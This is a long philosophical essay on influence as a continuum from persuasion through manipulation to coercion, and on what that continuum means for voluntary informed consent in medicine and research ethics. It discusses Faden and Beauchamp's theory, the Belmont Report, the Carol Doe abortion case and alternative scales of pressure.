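# Influence as a continuum from persuasion through manipulation to coercion

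## What does it mean to place manipulation between persuasion and coercion?

Influence is anything one party does that changes, or that the party hopes will change, what another believes, wants or does. It includes arguing, pleading, flattering, misleading, bargaining and threatening. Many writers in ethics rank forms of influence by how much control the influencer gains over the other person, with rational persuasion at one end, coercion at the other and manipulation somewhere between. The best-known version comes from medical ethics, where it helps determine whether a patient's agreement to treatment counts as the patient's own.

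*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, with Nancy King, 1986) gives the standard illustration of the continuum. A patient needs a drug. One doctor persuades him to take it by giving him reasons. Another coerces him into taking it. A third intimidates him by making clear that the doctor will be upset if he refuses. The patient still doubts that the drug is his best course, but he agrees because this seems likely to improve his relationship with the doctor. This patient "does not find it overwhelmingly difficult to resist", but resisting is "awkward and difficult" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018).

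Rational persuasion, the method of the doctor who argues, offers reasons that the person can weigh and reject. Coercion works by a credible threat of harm so severe that the person cannot resist it, or could not reasonably be expected to. *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) summarises the 1986 theory as defining manipulation as influence that is neither rational nor coercive and that works by altering a person's options or his perception of them. Other philosophers describe manipulation as trickery, as pressure or as playing on a weakness, and no definition is generally accepted. The doctor who would be upset tells no lie, but he makes refusal more unpleasant, though not so unpleasant that the patient couldn't refuse.

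Medical ethicists care about the difference because it bears on autonomy. Beauchamp and James Childress hold that a normal chooser acts autonomously when he acts intentionally, with understanding and without controlling influences that determine what he does, an account that Walker (2014) sets out and criticises in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*. Autonomy is the most common justification for requiring consent, and valid consent makes permissible what would otherwise wrong the person. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a doctor who examines a man's testicles for cancer with his consent does nothing wrong, but the same examination without consent is a serious transgression. The patient in the drug case says yes to all three doctors, but if the threat of displeasure controlled him, his yes may not have given that doctor permission.

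### Voluntary consent without a measure

The founding documents of research ethics require voluntary consent but offer little help with a case like this. *The Nuremberg Code* dates from the trials of physicians and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Its first point calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and requires a choice free of "any element of force, fraud, deceit, duress, over-reaching" or any other ulterior constraint or coercion. This lists kinds of influence without distinguishing degrees, and read literally, "any element" rules out even the slightest amount. That standard suited the camps, where nobody needed to measure the coercion, but it suits the consulting room much less well. If a doctor's displeasure counts as a constraint, a good deal of ordinary medicine fails the test, and if it does not count, the Code does not explain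 why.

*The Belmont Report*, issued in 1979 by a US national commission on research ethics, treats consent as valid only if the subject gives it voluntarily, free of coercion and undue influence. It defines coercion as an overt threat of harm that one person intentionally presents to another to obtain compliance. Undue influence works through an excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward or other overture, and an inducement that would ordinarily be acceptable can become undue when the subject is especially vulnerable. The report describes these influences as a continuum on which it is "impossible to state precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins".

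The Belmont Report names two clear cases of undue influence. In one, someone manipulates a person's decision by using a close relative who has a hold over him. In the other, someone threatens to cut off medical care that the person has a right to receive. The second looks a lot like coercion on the commission's own definition. So the report that brought the word "continuum" into American research ethics does not keep undue influence separate from coercion, and it mentions manipulation only as one way of exerting undue influence, not as a category of its own.

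Later debate mostly kept to the commission's two headings. In *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, Mandava and Millum (2013) point out that discussion of improper recruitment has concentrated on coercion and undue inducement. They describe a Dr. Khan, whose recruitment strategies would involve neither but would subtly manipulate people into being more likely to enrol, and ask how much of this manipulation is acceptable. *Persuasion or coercion?*, an analysis of community mental health care, found that professionals disagree about what "informal coercion" is and that the difference between persuasion and coercion remains controversial.

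Where a norm exists, it can be stricter than the case of the displeased doctor suggests. Suppose a practitioner asks her own patient to join a study that she runs, and the patient fears that his care will suffer if he declines, though she has said nothing to suggest it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's consent entry, bioethicists have normally treated such consent as invalid when the fear is well founded or when the practitioner instilled it on purpose. Many extend this to fears that she neither intended nor gave specific grounds for, because she holds so much more power than the patient does. The doctor in the 1986 case does intend his patient to worry, but about the relationship between them. Neither Nuremberg nor Belmont settles whether that worry is close enough to a fear for one's care.

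### Three claims in the word "continuum"

Writers who say that influence forms a continuum may mean any of three things, and they do not always say which. They may mean that control comes in degrees, so that some influences leave a person less able to do otherwise than others do. They may mean that the word "manipulation" has borderline cases, so that people who know every fact about the displeased doctor could still be unsure whether it applies. Or they may mean that wrongness comes in degrees, so that one influence can be somewhat worse than another with no point at which innocent influence becomes wrong.

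Three claims can each hold while the other two fail: that control comes in degrees, that manipulation has borderline cases, and that wrongness comes in degrees. Suppose doctors in a hospital can influence patients only by charging a fee for refusing a drug. The fee can be any amount, so control varies smoothly. But the hospital defines "manipulation" as any fee above twenty dollars, which leaves no borderline cases, and the only wrong is breaking the hospital's rule, which a doctor either does or does not do. Suppose instead that the doctors can only say "I'll be disappointed", which sways every patient equally and wrongs no one. Neither control nor wrongness varies, but people may still be unsure whether to call the sentence manipulation. In a third case, the doctors can only tell one lie, which works equally well on everyone and is always clearly manipulation. It leads some patients to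 take a vitamin and others to take a drug with crippling side effects, so only the wrongness varies.

Nobody works on such a ward. In real life control, doubtful classification and wrongness tend to shift together, which makes it easy to slide from one claim to another, and the Belmont commissioners arguably did. Their sentence starts from a range of influences, moves to the lack of a precise boundary, and names the two sides of that boundary with moral verdicts, "justifiable" and "undue". The range alone does not establish the rest. On the ward with the fee, control varies without a break and the line is perfectly precise. The commissioners may well have been right that no one can state their boundary exactly, but they needed some other reason for thinking so. (Whether borderline cases would mean that there is no line at all, as the sorites argument seems to show by moving in steps too small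 to matter, is a further question again.)

The claim about control is the hardest of the three to deny. The more harm a person is threatened with, the more the threat controls them, and sulking is easier to withstand than a threat to withdraw care.

Some philosophers defend the claim about borderline cases for reasons that have little to do with amounts of control. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that people connect "manipulation" with a list of features, among them deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on non-rational impulses, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen's 2025 book develops a similar idea. For Cohen, an influence is more manipulative the more it resembles the clearest examples, in such respects as exploiting psychological vulnerabilities or lacking transparency, and there is no clear boundary where manipulation stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's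 manipulation entry describes the result as a continuum. This continuum runs from clear manipulation to clear non-manipulation, so manipulation is at one end, whereas the scale in medical ethics puts it in the middle.

An influence that controls someone more is not always more wrong. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* illustrates this, at least for the validity of consent, with two invented cases. Betty's consent is valid although the influence on her is very hard to resist, while Alan's is invalid although he, as an experienced interviewee, can easily resist the influence on him. In more ordinary cases, such as a threat of bodily harm, an influence that is hard to resist does tend to invalidate consent, so the paper keeps resistibility as an "imperfect proxy" for what matters, the absence of illegitimate control. Readers may judge the invented cases differently, but medical practice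 supplies a parallel. If a doctor threatens a patient with slight pain unless she agrees, the prevailing ethos treats her consent as invalid, even when both know that the pain would not make her seriously worse off and so would not amount to coercion on the usual philosophical definition. A small amount of pressure apparently invalidates consent here because it is the wrong kind of pressure.

### Which influences are manipulative, and when is manipulation wrong?

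Philosophers separate the question of which influences are manipulative (the identification question) from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question). Answering one narrows the possible answers to the other but does not determine which is right.

The 1986 theory defines manipulation very broadly. Blumenthal-Barby objects that it covers a professor who promises her students extra credit for attending a lecture, and a man who flatters his partner to cheer her up after a hard day. Few people would call either a manipulator. A defender could reply that a technical term need not match ordinary speech, which seems fair as long as nobody draws moral conclusions from the label. But people do draw them, because the word "manipulation" still implies disapproval. If manipulation is also always wrong, whatever the consequences, the broad definition implies that rational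 persuasion is the only legitimate form of influence, which hardly anyone would accept.

Most philosophers avoid defining manipulation as wrongful influence, in the way that murder is defined as wrongful homicide. Allen Wood thinks moral argument works better when words like "manipulation" and "coercion" pick out objective facts, which can then be grounds for condemning an act. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) reports that Marcia Baron, by contrast, treats the common disapproval of manipulation as something a good theory has to explain. The choice matters for the scale because, if manipulation were wrongful by definition, we would have to know whether the displeased doctor did wrong before we could place him, and his place could not then help us judge whether he did wrong.

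Manipulation can be hard to identify even when its definition leaves morality out. Noggle retells a case of Joel Rudinow's in which Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him and the admitting officer refuses. Smith tells the officer that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later, the police, who have talked him down, bring him back, and the clinic admits him. Rudinow thinks it beyond question that Smith manipulated both the police and the officer, but he did so in different ways. He gave the police the false belief that he was a suicide risk. With the officer, he announced his plan beforehand and then changed the situation until there was no viable alternative to admitting him, which is more than a moderate amount of control. Anyone who thinks manipulation is always weaker than coercion has to explain the officer's position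 or deny that Smith manipulated him.

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong on balance. The usual counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. One response is that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong: it always counts against an act, but other considerations, such as the lives at stake, can outweigh it. Another is that manipulation is only *prima facie* wrong: it is presumed wrong, but in some situations the presumption lapses and the manipulation doesn't count against the act at all. On the first view, the interrogator should use an equally good method that isn't manipulative if he has one, while on the second he has no moral reason to prefer it. Baron combines the two views, holding that some manipulation, such as a feint in a game, is not wrong in any respect, and that when manipulation is wrong, other considerations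 can still outweigh the wrong. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, since much of what he counts as manipulation merely smooths over awkwardness between people.

These positions concern the weight of a moral reason, not how much control an influence exerts. A slight manipulation for a vile purpose can be morally worse than a heavy one that saves a city.

Blumenthal-Barby quotes Faden and Beauchamp as holding that "some manipulative influences are controlling" while others leave room for autonomous action. So on their theory too, calling the displeased doctor manipulative does not settle whether his patient validly consented. That depends on how controlling the doctor's displeasure was for this patient, and judging that requires a way of ranking influences by control that doesn't depend on what they are called.

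## How does the theory of informed consent rank influences?

Faden and Beauchamp begin the theoretical part of their 1986 book with autonomy, go on to consent and understanding, and leave coercion, manipulation and persuasion to the final chapter. This order lets them ask how much an influence controls someone before deciding whether to disapprove of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the book contains one of the earliest sustained philosophical discussions of manipulation, but Faden and Beauchamp needed that discussion mainly to work out when a patient's consent is his own.

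### Three conditions for autonomous action

An autonomous person is, roughly, someone able to govern his own life, but he doesn't do everything autonomously. *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter of Beauchamp and Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, gives the example of a capable patient who signs a consent form without reading it, perhaps because he trusts his doctor. He has not autonomously authorised the procedure, because he lacks important information about it. Conversely, people whom a court has declared incompetent may still autonomously choose their meals or refuse a drug. Assessing consent therefore means assessing a single action, such as one patient's agreement to one operation.

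The three conditions of autonomous action are intentionality, understanding and noncontrol (freedom from controlling influence). Only intentionality is all or nothing. A person either acts on a plan or does not, and the plan can include results he would rather avoid. Mariner's review of the book, *Informed Consent in the Post-Modern Era* (1988), mentions a patient who has surgery knowing that it may leave a scar. Under the theory, this patient intentionally consents to the scar. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint also acts intentionally, since he knows what he is doing and why. The theory therefore relies on noncontrol, not intentionality, to rule out coercion.

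Understanding and noncontrol both come in degrees. A patient may know what an operation is for but not how often it fails, and a threat may be mild or terrifying. Beauchamp and Childress illustrate the range with children, who start life almost entirely under other people's control and gradually become better able to resist influence and understand what they are doing.

Because two of the conditions come in degrees, actions can be more or less autonomous. Consent, however, needs a yes-or-no answer, so the theory requires substantial autonomy, meaning enough understanding and enough freedom from control. Full autonomy would be useless as a test, because people rarely if ever act with full understanding and under no influence. *Beyond Autonomy* (Bloche, 1996) quotes an earlier edition of Beauchamp and Childress's textbook, which says that a patient need be no better informed or more independent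 than someone who makes an investment, hires an employee or chooses a college. Few people would deny that a student chose her own college, even if she picked it partly to avoid hurting her parents. For Beauchamp and Childress, the cut-offs depend on the purpose of the decision.

An autonomous action has to meet all the conditions, so exceeding one cannot make up for falling short on another. Suppose a hospital tells one of its cardiologists to have a bypass operation or lose his job. He understands the operation better than almost any other patient could, but that does not reduce the hospital's control over him.

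Some philosophers require more than this. Gerald Dworkin, for instance, defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them in the light of higher-order preferences. On this view, an alcoholic who drinks despite wanting to stop is not acting autonomously. Beauchamp and Childress reply that a strong craving can itself produce the higher-order approval, which then does not show that the act is autonomous. They also point out that a shopper who has never reflected on her fondness for snacks would fail the test. The second reply matters more for consent, because a standard that disqualifies grocery shopping would also disqualify most agreements to surgery, whatever the doctor did.

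### From persuasion to coercion

Persuasion stands at the end of the scale where influences do not control a person at all, but it can still be frightening. Faden and Beauchamp discuss warnings and predictions under the heading of persuasion. A doctor who truthfully tells a patient that he will probably die without a drug may frighten him badly, but she did not create the danger and cannot withdraw it. If he has no sensible alternative to taking the drug, that is because of his illness, and the doctor still does not control him.

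Coercion lies at the controlling end of the continuum. On the definition that Bloche sets out, it requires a credible threat too severe to resist, presented with the intention of influencing the other person. In an earlier chapter of the book, which Mariner quotes, Faden and Beauchamp add that the influence must succeed and that the harm must be unwanted and avoidable. This is much narrower than everyday usage. For example, a gunman whose victim ignores the threat and walks away has not coerced anyone. Offers never coerce, however tempting, though Faden and Beauchamp hold that a "genuine offer" differs from a "veiled threat" in more than its wording.

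The theory also holds that circumstances cannot coerce. Bloche imagines a patient with a life-threatening cancer whose doctor accurately advises her that only a disfiguring operation can improve her chances. The cancer is a severe and credible threat, and she may well find it irresistible. But nobody is using it to get their way, so the theory implies that she can consent autonomously. Faden and Beauchamp grant that people in desperate circumstances may not be free, but deny that they have therefore lost their autonomy. Bloche complains that Faden and Beauchamp never explain the difference.

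He also explains that they need this restriction because, if illness could coerce, a great many seriously ill people would be unable to consent to anything, and it would be hard to say why doctors should ask them. Harold Lasswell's definition of coercion, which requires only a high degree of constraint or inducement, would have this result. Bloche is right that the restriction suits people who want to change how doctors behave, but it isn't arbitrary, because doctors can stop threatening patients but often can't stop a patient's cancer.

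The ranking is supposed to be descriptive. Faden wrote to Bloche in 1992 that finding a public policy coercive or manipulative implies nothing about whether it is right or wrong. Some coercive policies will be justified and others will not.

### Why manipulation takes up a stretch of the scale

Manipulation covers everything between persuasion and coercion. The 1986 definition, as Bloche quotes it, requires that the influence be intentional and successful but does not mention its strength.

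The threshold of substantial autonomy therefore falls within the category of manipulation. Coercion has to be irresistible, but manipulation already defeats autonomy when the person cannot "reasonably easily" resist it. So some manipulation is too weak to be coercion but strong enough to invalidate consent, while weaker manipulation leaves consent intact.

The displeased doctor is a hard case for this standard. His patient could refuse, though only with some awkwardness, so the doctor does not coerce him. Even without coercion, the validity of the patient's consent depends on whether he could resist reasonably easily despite that awkwardness.

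Faden and Beauchamp treat influence as a continuous variable. Summaries of the theory often lose this point, which can make manipulation look like a single grade, half compatible with consent, between persuasion, which is always compatible, and coercion, which never is. Mariner recognises the continuum but concludes that Faden and Beauchamp ultimately condemn only coercion as incompatible with substantial autonomy. On her reading, a doctor could apply any pressure short of the irresistible and still obtain a valid consent. The passages on manipulation that Bloche and Blumenthal-Barby cite from the final chapter of the book rule this out.

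Faden and Beauchamp also avoid the opposite extreme of treating every manipulation as incompatible with autonomy. They define manipulation so broadly that this view would leave very few people able to consent to anything. The philosopher James Stacey Taylor holds a respectable position close to it. On his view, if someone successfully manipulates a person into doing what she would not otherwise have done, her autonomy with respect to that action suffers.

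### Manipulating options, information and feelings

Faden and Beauchamp divide manipulation into manipulation of options, manipulation of information and psychological manipulation. Manipulating someone's options means changing which choices he has or what their consequences will be. Blumenthal-Barby's list of their examples includes offers, incentives, adding or removing alternatives, and threats of punishment that the person can resist. The displeased doctor manipulates options, since he attaches a small penalty to refusal.

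Suppose a researcher offers a destitute man a large sum to join a risky trial. Under this theory, an offer cannot coerce him, but it can control him if he can't reasonably easily turn it down. The theory can therefore account for the worry about undue inducement without calling payments coercion.

A speaker can manipulate information by lying, withholding facts, exaggerating them, or arranging true ones so that the listener draws a predictable conclusion. Blumenthal-Barby discusses a physician who wants her patient to agree to surgery, so she tells him the survival rate rather than the mortality rate. The physician says nothing false, and the patient could work out one figure from the other. *Respect for Autonomy* describes an outright lie. A patient with inoperable, incurable cancer asked his physician, "I don't have cancer, do I?", and the physician told him that he was as good as he had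 been ten years ago. If the patient then put off making a will or planned a long journey, he made those decisions without the most important fact, although nobody had pressured him. Beauchamp and Childress think that such a lie infringes respect for autonomy but might still be justified if it did enough good.

Psychological manipulation includes flattery, inducing guilt, playing on fear or emotional weakness, subliminal suggestion, and setting off mental processes that the person will find hard to reverse. For example, a transplant coordinator might tell a hesitant kidney donor that his sister has always called him the generous one. The remark gives him no new option and may be true. If it works, it is because he would now feel ashamed to refuse.

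Many real influences belong to more than one kind. A doctor who exaggerates the danger of leaving a lump alone both misinforms her patient and frightens him. This isn't much of a problem for the theory, because the kind of manipulation doesn't determine whether the patient's choice was autonomous.

### Two tests, and whose resistance counts

Two things do settle it, according to Blumenthal-Barby's account of the book: how easy or difficult the person finds it to resist, and how far the influence interferes with his substantial understanding. The tests match the two conditions of autonomous action that come in degrees. Resistance matters most where someone manipulates options, because a patient who hears an explicit threat usually understands his situation only too well. Understanding matters most where someone manipulates information. A patient who believes a lie feels nothing to resist,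 and by the test of resistance alone a skilled liar might seem to exert no control at all. Psychological manipulation can fail either test. (Blumenthal-Barby objects that hidden influences still slip past the test of resistance, and that the test of understanding catches too many innocent cases.)

Under the heading "A Subjective Criterion of Resistibility", Faden and Beauchamp judge whether an influence is resistible by how the person under it responds, not by how a sensible or average person would. Suppose a doctor tells two patients that she will be very disappointed if they refuse a drug. One grew up believing that one does not contradict a doctor, and the other is a retired judge who enjoys contradicting people. The doctor's words may control the first patient and leave the judge unaffected. In that case only the judge's consent would be valid, even though the doctor behaved the same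 way towards both.

That seems right if consent is supposed to show that the choice was the patient's own. It helps the doctor less, because she must decide what to say before she knows how either of them will react. Bloche reports that Faden and Beauchamp therefore recommend basing policy on evidence and predictions about how most people would respond. A hospital that followed this advice might permit the sentence because most patients can resist it, and would obtain some invalid consents while following its rule. It might also forbid something that would not have influenced the judge.

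Faden and Beauchamp describe resistibility as measurable but decline to suggest how to measure it, and they concede that relying so heavily on it without a deeper analysis leaves "a certain incompleteness". Bloche thinks that no amount of evidence would fill this gap, because whether a patient who gave in could have held out is a question about something that never happened. He argues that people answer it by consulting their views about how much pressure a person ought to withstand. Someone who cares a great deal about women's control over childbearing may judge a threat to withdraw prenatal care irresistible, whereas someone else may say that a woman can go without such care and quite possibly come to no harm. The law also sets different thresholds for different purposes, and many pressures that would void a contract would not make a confession involuntary.

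This argument would also rule out well-founded judgments that people make all the time about what would have happened, for instance that a glass would have broken if it had fallen. A patient's history of standing up to doctors is evidence about whether she could have stood up to this one, and so is the behaviour of similar patients under similar pressure. But Bloche's argument is much stronger about the standard for manipulation. Evidence might show how difficult it was for her to refuse, but not how much difficulty still counts as "reasonably easy", because that depends on what it is fair to expect of someone who is ill.

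### Later versions of the theory

In *Respect for Autonomy*, Beauchamp and Childress keep the main structure of the 1986 theory, including the need for cut-off points on both understanding and noncontrol. In discussing voluntariness, they treat coercion and manipulation as the key categories of influence.

Beauchamp and Childress disagree with the earlier book about what can control a person. In 1986, Faden and Beauchamp reserved the word "control" for intentional acts by other people, who are responsible for those acts and could eliminate them. Beauchamp and Childress also include internal states, such as mental illness, that take away a person's self-direction. A patient with severe anorexia, for example, may understand quite well what will happen if she refuses food. Under the 1986 definition her illness can't control her, because it isn't anyone's act. If she acts intentionally and with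 understanding, it is hard to see how the theory could deny that her refusal is autonomous. On Beauchamp and Childress's account, her illness may have controlled her.

In 1986, Faden and Beauchamp wrote that situational factors cannot control anyone's actions, no matter how desperate the person's position is. Nelson, Beauchamp and colleagues also loosen this rule in *The Concept of Voluntary Consent* (2011). They hold that an action is voluntary if it is intentional and substantially free from controlling influences, but add that constraining situations can undermine voluntariness, depending on the circumstances and the person's psychological capacities.

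The later view is more believable, but it is harder to apply. If illness and hardship can control people, the scale no longer measures only what one party does to another, and Bloche's cancer patient is no longer an easy case, because someone has to judge whether her situation overwhelmed her. Nelson and colleagues nevertheless maintain that their account, unlike others in bioethics, is not value-laden, and they propose a measure of voluntariness that draws on people's own sense of how much control they had. This measure fits the subjective criterion well, but a person's report that she felt under pressure still has to be compared with some standard of how much pressure is too much.

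The textbook leaves accepted authority off its scale, though it might look like a controlling influence. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion because his faith forbids it is following an authority, but Beauchamp and Childress see no conflict with autonomy as long as he accepts that authority as legitimate. They argue that if a religious upbringing were enough to make a refusal nonautonomous, many choices based on confidence in an institution would also be unworthy of respect, including a patient's decision to take his doctor's advice.

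### From influence to verdict

In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, the eighth chapter of their 1986 book, Faden and Beauchamp say that a patient gives informed consent if he intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and in substantial absence of control by others. An autonomous action that authorises nothing is therefore not consent. Authorising is more than going along with a proposal. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal has not given permission for it, and a patient may submit to a doctor's orders in the same way. A patient who authorises treatment uses his own authority to give the doctor a right to proceed, and accepts some of the responsibility for what follows.

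Faden and Beauchamp distinguish autonomous authorisation from effective consent, which is consent that satisfies the rules of a hospital or legal system. They describe a nineteen-year-old who, after careful discussion, gives a kidney to her injured twin sister in a state where the legal age for consenting to surgery is twenty-one. She has autonomously authorised the operation, but her consent is not effective. In a later encyclopedia entry, Beauchamp and Faden (1995) say that autonomous authorisation should be the benchmark for judging the rules, although institutions may also weigh factors such as efficiency and fairness to their staff.

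A lawsuit that Bloche describes shows how the parts of the theory work together. In November 1988 a nurse at a New York hospital told a woman in her fifth month of pregnancy, called Carol Doe in the court papers, that she had HIV. By Ms. Doe's account, the staff told her that her chances of having a baby with AIDS were "great" and that an abortion was desirable. Three days later, she alleged, the chief of obstetrics told her that it would be wrong not to have an abortion, that an infected child would burden society, and that the hospital's high-risk clinic would no longer treat her. She says she wanted to continue the pregnancy and pleaded to stay. The hospital referred her to another one, where she had an abortion three weeks later. The doctor described a far less directive conversation and said he had referred her because the other hospital was better qualified to treat pregnant women with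 HIV.

The 1986 theory counts something as an influence only if someone intends it to affect a person's decision. Ms. Doe's infection and the danger to her child weighed on her more heavily than anything else, but under this theory they cannot have controlled her, because no one was using them to move her. The loss of the clinic counts only if the doctor meant it to affect her decision, and not if he was simply sending her to a better-equipped hospital. Much therefore depends on his purpose, and the two accounts differ about it.

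Suppose her account is accurate and he did mean to press her. She was already a patient of the clinic, so withdrawing its care looks like a threat rather than the absence of an offer. The threat was credible, since the chief of obstetrics could presumably carry it out. To be coercion, it must also have been irresistible to her. Bloche mentions three relevant factors: whether she could get care elsewhere, how strongly she wanted the child, and what the clinician was asking of her. She did want the child, and an abortion is a great deal to ask, but another hospital was willing to see her. The threat was therefore probably not irresistible, and the doctor probably did not coerce her.

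It may still have been controlling manipulation, depending on whether Ms. Doe could resist it reasonably easily. She had received a devastating diagnosis three days earlier, she was in a high-risk programme, and she had previously had a child with spina bifida. Telling her that she would be doing wrong could have added guilt to her fear of losing her doctors, though it could also be seen as a moral argument that she was free to reject. Because the criterion is subjective, her pleading to stay is evidence that the threat weighed on her, although it does not prove that the threat decided the matter. Most people would doubt that this was reasonably easy to resist, and if they are right, her consent was invalid.

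There is also doubt about whether Ms. Doe understood her decision. Some counsellors at the time told pregnant women that the risk of passing on HIV was unknown but might be as high as 65 per cent. By the mid-1990s, estimates for women without preventive treatment had fallen to between 25 and 35 per cent. It is unclear whether anyone gave Ms. Doe a figure. If the staff exaggerated the risk on purpose, they manipulated information. If they believed the higher estimate, they did not manipulate her, but she may still have misunderstood the most important fact about her decision. Under the theory, ignorance can defeat autonomy whatever its source, while pressure can do so only if someone applies it on purpose.

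On the doctor's account, by contrast, Ms. Doe received advice and an honest referral. Medical ethicists usually hold that a doctor can make a recommendation without compromising the patient's autonomy, so her consent would be valid as long as she understood enough and actually authorised the abortion. Genetic counsellors, however, had avoided giving opinions on childbearing since the early 1970s, and some critics thought that any advice against having a child was coercive when it came from someone with so much more power than the patient.

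Bloche argues that if a doctor makes a woman's care conditional on her not having a child, the theory lets us conclude equally well that this destroys her autonomous choice or that it doesn't. This criticism seems too harsh, because the theory separates the questions on which the answer depends, and most of them are questions of fact: what the doctor intended, what other care she could get, and what she believed about the risk. But it leaves a gap when the answer depends on how much resistance it is reasonable to expect of her.

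The second hospital may have put no pressure on her and obtained a signed form that satisfied every rule, which would make her consent effective. But the theory requires a substantial absence of control by others for an authorisation to be autonomous, and its definition does not limit those others to the people asking for consent. If the first doctor's threat controlled her, she did not autonomously authorise the abortion, and the second hospital could have followed all its procedures without finding this out.

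## What other scales of influence have been proposed, and what do they measure?

Faden and Beauchamp rank influences by how much control one person gains over another, and they judge control largely by how hard the influence is to resist. Several other scales rank influences by pressure or force, regardless of how a particular person responded. One ranks them by how much they engage a person's ability to think through a decision, and another by how closely they resemble the clearest examples of manipulation. Manipulation is in the middle of some of these scales and at the end of others, and a few leave it out.

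### Scales of pressure

The philosopher of law Joel Feinberg ranks ways of getting people to act by how much force each one exerts. His "spectrum of force", quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, runs from compulsion through compulsive pressure, coercion, coercive pressure, manipulation, persuasion and enticement to simple requests. Compulsion in the strict sense leaves a person nothing to decide, as when guards carry a protester out of a building. Coercion leaves the person a decision but attaches a penalty to one of the options.

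Feinberg's scale ranks some influences as weaker than persuasion, which is the weakest on Faden and Beauchamp's. This makes sense if his scale measures force. A doctor who explains that a patient will go blind without an operation leaves him much less room to say no than a doctor who asks him to come back on Thursday. Feinberg draws the line between forcing someone to act and merely getting him to act "somewhere in the manipulation or persuasion part of the scale". Like Faden and Beauchamp, he puts an important threshold well below coercion, but he seems to allow that even persuasion can force someone to act, which they would deny.

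Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) also put manipulation between persuasion and coercion, but they use a different test at each border. Influence becomes manipulative when the influencer stops trying, in good faith, to convince the other person that an act fits that person's own rational assessment of the outcomes. Instead he tries to "procure or engineer the needed assent" by deliberately pressing on whatever he thinks is manipulable in the person's motives. Influence becomes coercive when the incentives are so strong that "it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person not to so act".

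The lower border of manipulation therefore depends on the influencer's intentions, and the upper border on the strength of the incentive. Suppose a doctor tells her patient that she would be very disappointed if he refused a drug. She manipulates him if she says this because she knows he dreads disappointing people, but not if she blurts it out because she is worried. Stronger disappointment would not turn honest worry into manipulation, so the scale measures strength only from manipulation upwards.

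At the border between manipulation and coercion, Kligman and Culver ask about rational people in general, whereas Faden and Beauchamp ask about the particular patient. Kligman and Culver would presumably say that the disappointed doctor coerces neither the deferential patient nor the retired judge. That spares the doctor blame but gives the deferential patient no protection. Kligman and Culver also write of "incentives," which can include offers, whereas Faden and Beauchamp hold that offers never coerce. Kligman and Culver may have had only threats in mind, but if we take the word literally, some offers are coercive because they are too generous for a rational person to turn down.

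Psychiatrists have a practical reason to rank pressures, because the law sometimes lets them treat people who refuse. George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum distinguish five levels, in ascending order: persuasion, interpersonal leverage, inducements, threats and compulsory treatment. Interpersonal leverage is possible when a patient depends emotionally on a clinician, who can then influence him by showing disappointment. The displeased doctor in the 1986 theory belongs at this level. A clinician might offer a cigarette or a walk as an inducement to take a tablet, or threaten a patient with a compulsory stay in hospital.

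No level of this hierarchy is called "manipulation", and none needs to be if the question is only how hard staff are pushing. But the hierarchy leaves out some kinds of influence. A nurse who hides a tablet in a patient's jam puts no pressure on him, since he doesn't know there is anything to refuse, yet few people would rank this below an honest argument. Charles Lidz and colleagues include deception in a list of nine forms of pressure in psychiatry, along with giving orders and showing force. Their list doesn't have to place deception above or below the other forms, as a hierarchy would.

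The order of the levels is also open to question. Szmukler and Appelbaum rank inducements as stronger than a clinician's disappointment, although a patient may find it much harder to let down the only person who visits him than to forgo a cigarette. The difference between an inducement and a threat often depends on what the patient could already count on. If a housing programme provides flats only to people who take their medication, the condition looks like an inducement to someone on the waiting list and a threat to someone who already lives there.

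*Public Health: Ethical Issues*, a 2007 report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, ranks public-health policies by how far they intrude on people's choices. The lowest rung of its "intervention ladder" is to do nothing or simply monitor the situation. The higher rungs are, in order, to provide information, enable choices (by building cycle lanes, for example), change the default, offer incentives, impose disincentives such as cigarette taxes, restrict choice, and eliminate choice, as when governments isolate people with a dangerous infection. The council requires a stronger justification for each higher rung.

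The ladder has no rung for manipulation either. Changing the default comes closest, since a diner who gets salad because he didn't ask for chips may never have thought about the choice. But manipulation can occur on other rungs too. Photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets inform people and also frighten them. The ladder ranks policies by which options they leave open and how difficult or expensive those options are, so it doesn't distinguish a frightening label from a plain one.

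Paul Griffiths and Caroline West (2015) object to putting doing nothing at the bottom of the ladder. If it is the least intrusive policy, and intrusion needs justifying, every public-health measure appears to reduce people's autonomy. They propose a balanced ladder, with doing nothing at zero in the middle, on which a policy can score above zero if it makes people better able to run their own lives. For example, a health service that teaches diabetics to manage their own insulin is influencing them, but it also gives them more control than they had before.

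This objection applies to any scale whose best possible score means no pressure. Faden and Beauchamp's ranking of control also stops at zero, so a doctor who patiently explains an operation scores no better on it than one who says nothing. In their theory, the explanation can count in the doctor's favor only under the separate condition of understanding.

In *An Elusive Concept*, the opening chapter of his book on manipulation, Cohen (2025) raises a more basic objection. He thinks pressure often has nothing to do with manipulation, and that where it does, the ranking is wrong. If someone mentions an option first because he knows people tend to pick whatever comes first, he manipulates them without putting any pressure on them.

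To show that the ranking is wrong, he asks the reader to imagine two encounters in an alley. In one, a gang member demands a man's shoes and threatens to beat him up if he refuses. In the other, a rich man who likes to toy with people offers a million dollars for the same shoes. The owner may well find the money harder to resist than the threat. Yet most people would say that the gang member coerces him and the rich man manipulates him, and would treat only his consent to the rich man as valid. Similarly, a teenager may ignore the risk of arrest but do almost anything if a girl he is infatuated with says she would think he was cool for doing it.

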